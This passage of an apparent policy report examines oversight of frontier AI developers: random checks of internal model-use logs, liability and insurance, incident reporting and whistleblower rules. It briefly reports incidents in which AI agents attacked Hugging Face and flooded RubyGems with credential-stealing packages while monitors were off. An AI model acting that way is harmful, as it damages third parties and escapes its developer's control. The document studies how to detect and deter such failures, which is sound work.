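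All three bills would have the new regulator run a system of evaluations. How predictable that system is would therefore depend heavily on the regulator's detailed rules for when evaluations take place, how missing records are treated and who does the testing.

The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay these auditors, they will have the same influence over them that Gujarat's factories had over their own auditors.

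In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. Such examinations would cover a period that outsiders now mostly miss, but a company could still weaken its safeguards after passing one.

### A random check of internal use

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company monitors its own use of its most capable models. The regulator requires the company to log every internal job in which such a model can use tools. Each entry records the model, the person responsible, the computing power used, whether the model could reach the internet, which safeguards and monitors were on, and what staff did about any alerts. The log goes straight into storage that the company can't edit.

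Every Monday the regulator's computer draws a number that gives the company a one-in-four chance of a check that week. This averages 13 checks a year, and a company that had one last week can't relax. When its number comes up, four examiners arrive the next morning and spend the rest of the week on site. They do four things:

1. They choose 200 jobs from the previous three months and read the full records. Half come from the riskiest categories, such as hacking tests and models without safeguards, and half come from all jobs at random.
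2. They compare the computing power in the log with readings from the data centers. Any that the log doesn't explain counts as unmonitored.
3. They run a harmless program that imitates a model trying to reach a forbidden address, and time how long the security team takes to respond.
4. They interview some of the people who ran the jobs, without their managers.

Examiners need permission to read any job record and speak to any employee. They can work on the company's premises and machines, and they don't need a copy of the model's weights.

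If 2% of the company's jobs run without a monitor, the 100 jobs chosen from the whole log have an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only one job in a thousand runs without a monitor, a single check will probably miss the problem, but 13 checks have about a 73% chance of finding at least one such job. Choosing the other 100 jobs by category also matters. OpenAI did not use its monitors during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the record of almost any job in that category would have revealed the gap, though the examiners would still have had to recognize that it was dangerous.

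A check like this also needs a large enough penalty. By OpenAI's estimate, monitoring $10 million of computing costs about $2 million. If a company that skipped monitoring had a 90% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $2.2 million to make monitoring cheaper, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation and its own losses from an accident. California can impose at most $1 million per violation, so a single penalty would not be enough. Lazear's drivers also ignored hidden patrols when the fine was too small.

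Random checks suit work that can change from one week to the next. For things that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch, Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year. The regulator could announce those reviews in advance, since a company can't easily reorganize its management in a week.

### Trade secrets, scarce examiners, delay and capture

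AI companies have valuable secrets, and every outsider with access is another person for thieves to target. But the check above relies mainly on job records, which examiners can read without taking anything away. Companies also manage similar risks in mergers by letting a buyer's "clean team" study a rival's confidential files if its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

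Secure hardware may eventually let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to the company. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A harder problem is that the same few examiners would visit competing companies and might unintentionally pass ideas between them.

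The shortage of examiners is serious, though sampling reduces the number needed. Four people working for 13 weeks at each company is 52 person-weeks. Six companies would require 312 person-weeks, or about seven full-time examiners, plus people to prepare the checks and write up the results. Permanent teams at every company would require many more. If the regulator hired examiners from the companies' own safety teams, it could reduce the safety work it was trying to protect.

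Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let specialists help if they disclose theirs.

Requiring approval before release is more likely to delay a product than random checks are, because inspectors can read last month's records without holding up next month's release. A level 2 audit takes months, and the company may have replaced the model before it ends. California's employers suffered no measurable loss from inspections, but most of them were not racing to release a product before a competitor. A regulator could require prior approval only for the most serious dangers, where a delay of some weeks matters little compared with the possible harm, and use random checks for the rest.

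Capture is the most worrying objection because of what happened in Chinese cities. Limits on examiners' consulting, on their years at one company and on being hired there afterward each block one route to influence, but a company may find others. Having a second team recheck the same records can catch favoritism whatever its cause. If the first team keeps finding fewer unmonitored jobs than the second, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

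People who recheck audits could also start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that this might have happened in Gujarat if the experiment had lasted longer than two years. In China, researchers could detect the problem because they had satellite readings that no city could influence. For AI companies, the closest equivalent may be the electricity meters at their data centers, which can reveal a large computing job missing from the log.

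## Liability, insurance, incident reports and whistleblowers

Inspectors can find neglect only where they look, but liability makes a company pay for an accident wherever it starts. Insurance can turn that distant cost into a yearly bill. Both raise the share of the harm that the company bears. Incident reports and whistleblowers raise the chance that someone learns about neglect, including in places no inspector visits. In the earlier example of a firm with two sites, a large enough rise in either that share or that chance would have led the firm to protect the dangerous site.

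### Damage greater than the firm's assets

Liability works worst for the largest accidents, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay what it owes its victims "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that leaves him liable for $30,000. If a firm has assets A and causes a larger amount of damage D, the share of harm it bears is at most

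s = A ÷ D

A company with $50 billion would pay for all of a $10 billion accident, half of a $100 billion one and 5% of a $1 trillion one. Every accident of $50 billion or more would cost it the same. It would therefore rather prevent a $50 billion accident with a 2% chance of happening than a $1 trillion accident with a 1% chance, although the expected damage from the second is ten times as large.

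Some frontier AI companies are worth far more than $50 billion on the stock market, and their shareholders would lose much of that value after a disaster, even if the victims received none of it. The companies therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than their cash reserves alone would give them. But shareholders would lose about as much in a disaster that killed a thousand people as in one that killed a million.

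Firms can also limit what they could lose in a lawsuit by owning less. Some New York taxi owners borrowed heavily against their licenses, which left little for an injured pedestrian to collect. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as firms moved dangerous work into companies with few assets.

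One remedy is to restrict dangerous work to firms that can pay for the harm they might cause. Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds in the early 2000s, so that money would be available if they abandoned a polluting well. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about one producer in twenty left the market, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. Small producers that stayed in the market drilled less, and pollution fell. Shavell (2005) warns that such rules also exclude some small firms whose work would have been worth the risk. The remedy would be hard to apply to the worst AI accidents, because hardly any company could put up a trillion dollars.

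### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can be better than strict liability at making a firm careful when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it might owe.

Suppose that the company with $50 billion has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. A precaution that costs $80 million a year would halve that chance, which is worth $1 billion a year to society. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the company's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, a saving that is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the court regards this precaution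 as reasonable care, taking it cuts the expected payment from $100 million to zero, so the company takes it.

That advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is. When nobody can measure a hazard well, judges would probably rely on industry standards and the company's own documents. The company would then again have a reason to put effort into whatever an outsider will later read. Strict liability avoids this because the court only has to decide who caused the harm.

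The Future of Life Institute (2026) prefers strict liability, and in July it published a model state bill that would apply it to catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses, ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That seems right for accidents a developer could pay for, but less so for those too large for it to cover.

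So far, the new AI laws mostly do not cover liability. California's SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm from their models, unlike SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence and product law, but they may struggle to prove who was at fault when a model acted on its own.

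Two proposals in Congress would address that gap, but neither is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face was such an action. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

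### When insurance makes firms safer

Insurance might make a firm careless, because the firm no longer pays for its own accidents. Shavell finds that a fully insured firm still takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set its premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, insurance weakens the firm's motive to take care. In his example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators.

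Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the man with $30,000 bought full coverage for the $100,000 accident, 70% of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay himself. A government that wants such firms to have insurance usually has to require it.

Leaking fuel tanks at gas stations provide some of the best evidence that insurance can prevent accidents. Michigan used to have a public fund that paid to clean up leaks, whatever condition the tank was in. After the fund closed in the 1990s, stations needed private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks early.

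Insurers could do this because a tank's age and type are easy to check, and because tanks leak often enough to show which kinds are dangerous. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. If six frontier companies went ten years without one, an insurer would have 60 company-years of data. Even if each company had a 5% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance of a record that clean (0.95⁶⁰), so the insurer couldn't confidently rule out a risk that high. The models would also have changed completely over those ten years.

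### Nuclear operators who insure and rate each other

Nuclear power has had similarly few accidents, so its insurers have relied partly on judging how well people work. American operators must buy about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total comes to roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion, so the American pool would have covered about 8% of it.

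The pool is too small to cover the worst accident, but it gives each operator a reason to worry about the others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to observe a plant at work. The institute then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and privately tells the industry's chief executives the results. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reports that peer pressure makes a bad rating embarrassing and that the ratings also affect premiums at the industry's jointly owned insurer.

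It is hard to test whether those premiums follow hazard or paperwork, because the ratings are secret. There are some reasons to think they follow hazard. The raters watch people at work instead of only reading documents, and their own employers would share the cost of a missed danger. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year at the average American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't credit the whole drop to the institute and the insurers.

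The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a reason to doubt that ratings and inspections reliably catch serious damage. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years, and neither the industry's raters nor the government's inspectors had caught it. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the regulator about its own inspections.

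### Insurance for AI companies

Insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

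Some insurers sell AI cover, mostly to businesses worried about ordinary failures such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information. These losses are small and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with certification against its own standard. An insurer that certifies its customers has a better incentive than the laboratories that certified payment terminals, because it pays when a customer it approved has an accident. But an insurer, too, can lose no more than it owns. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have combined capital of roughly $700 billion.

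A shared pool like the nuclear one might help even if it covered only a small part of the worst case. If each frontier company had to pay $5 billion after a rival's disaster, it would have a reason to send engineers to inspect its rivals. The companies would have to overcome their fear of losing secrets to each other, which electricity producers hardly needed to worry about.

### Learning from near misses in aviation

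On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. It removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations get no such protection. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

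Without the waiver, pilots would expect to lose money by reporting their own violations. Suppose a pilot strays from his assigned altitude and has a 5% chance of being caught and fined $1,000. Staying silent costs him $50 on average, while reporting himself costs $1,000. With the waiver, reporting costs him nothing and protects him from the fine if he is caught.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law to give air traffic controllers immunity and confidentiality when they reported incidents, and to make it an offense not to report them. According to the Danish air traffic control service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The risk can't have grown 60-fold in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously not have reported.

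Many of the new reports were surely trivial, though, and it is hard to show how many accidents such schemes prevent, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. These schemes also miss whatever the people on the spot don't notice.

### Incident reports for AI

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Most of these requirements apply to harm that has already happened, so they would not cover many events like the United crew's escape.

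OpenAI told the European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It did not tell them about an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI may not have had to report it. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. It is also unclear how far the law covers models that a company uses only internally.

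California requires companies to report even less: the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The state can share a report with other government bodies but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, which was the problem in 1974. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 at all.

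The Institute for Law & AI proposes that companies report certain events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, even if they cause no harm. Companies would also report near misses, and the state could compel records and warn other developers confidentially. A list of observable events is harder to evade than the current test for deception by a model, which relies on the company's own judgment of the risk.

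The rules may change soon. Under an executive order, California officials must recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The institute suggests that the European Union adopt a version of aviation's protection for people who report incidents.

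Granting immunity for reporting an incident is riskier with companies than with pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake rarely profited from it, while a company may have saved millions by leaving its monitors off. If a report always brought immunity, a company could neglect safety and avoid the penalty by reporting the incident afterward. To discourage this, a regulator could waive the penalty for the first incident of a given kind and double it for a repeat.

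### Whistleblowers and rewards

Employees often know about neglect long before any accident. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. A person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and typically receives 15–30% of the money recovered. This mostly affects healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because false bills may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice than false accounts.

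Whistleblowers need some reward because speaking up often damages their careers. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Rewards also attract bad information. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. It received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An agency without enough staff to sort through tips could miss an important one.

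Rewards based on recovered money work better for fraud than for safety risks. A hospital that overcharges the government owes the money back, but a company that skips a safety test may owe nothing until somebody gets hurt. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, the reward would be $300,000, but an AI researcher with company shares could lose far more by leaving.

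### Protection for AI company employees

California protects AI whistleblowers but does not reward them. Under SB 53, any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a false statement about the company's safety framework. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter.

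The protection has large gaps. It leaves out outside evaluators and contractors, although AI companies often use contractors to test models. To be protected when reporting a lawful but dangerous practice, an employee must reasonably believe that the danger reaches the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is hard to estimate. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. The law protects reports to managers and government, so employees who take their concerns to a newspaper can't count on protection.

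New York's RAISE Act is one of the few AI frameworks with no whistleblower protection of its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But the state's general law protects people who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person. In Congress, members of both parties have introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Lawfare reports that support for the bill grew after OpenAI tried in 2024 to stop departing employees from criticizing the company.

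These laws could uncover the kind of neglect that a launch-day report leaves out, because employees can see internal use every day. They would help less with a danger that nobody at the company has recognized. That seems to be what happened when OpenAI missed a warning in May 2026, since nothing suggests that anyone tried to alert the authorities and failed.

### Preparing for the lawsuit instead of the accident

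Each of these mechanisms gives a company a new reason to work on looking safe. A company that fears lawsuits may spend money on whatever will look good in court. American soldiers treated in military hospitals traditionally could not sue for malpractice, while their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that doctors who can be sued provide some care to protect themselves.

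A worse response is to avoid creating written evidence of danger. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In a 2008 presentation, the company advised staff not to use words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports, and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. An internal investigation found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to. Engineers who can't write down a danger will find it harder to persuade anyone to fix it.

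AI companies could react the same way. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, generally supports using liability law against AI companies but expects it to discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He thinks courts can't fix this by improving their doctrine. According to Mission Local, the independent researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine OpenAI's security failures or how well it responded. A lawyer expecting lawsuits might well recommend such limits, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for them.

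Lawmakers can unintentionally make paperwork even more valuable. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for a disaster that killed 100 people if the developer had published the required safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. Under such a rule, a company could save more money by publishing a report than by preventing the disaster.

A weakness of reporting duties is that they cover only what a company detects. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California receives summaries only of the internal risk assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less. The institute would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also make companies preserve the evidence of an incident for five years, so that a lawyer couldn't quietly have it destroyed.

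Aviation combines frank accident reports with liability. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but victims' families can still sue the airline and prove their case from the underlying facts. This works because investigators can usually reconstruct a crash from the wreckage and the flight recorders, even if the airline is unwilling to help. A similar system for AI would depend on logs that the developer can't edit or delete, because a model that breaks into another company's computers leaves no physical wreckage to examine.
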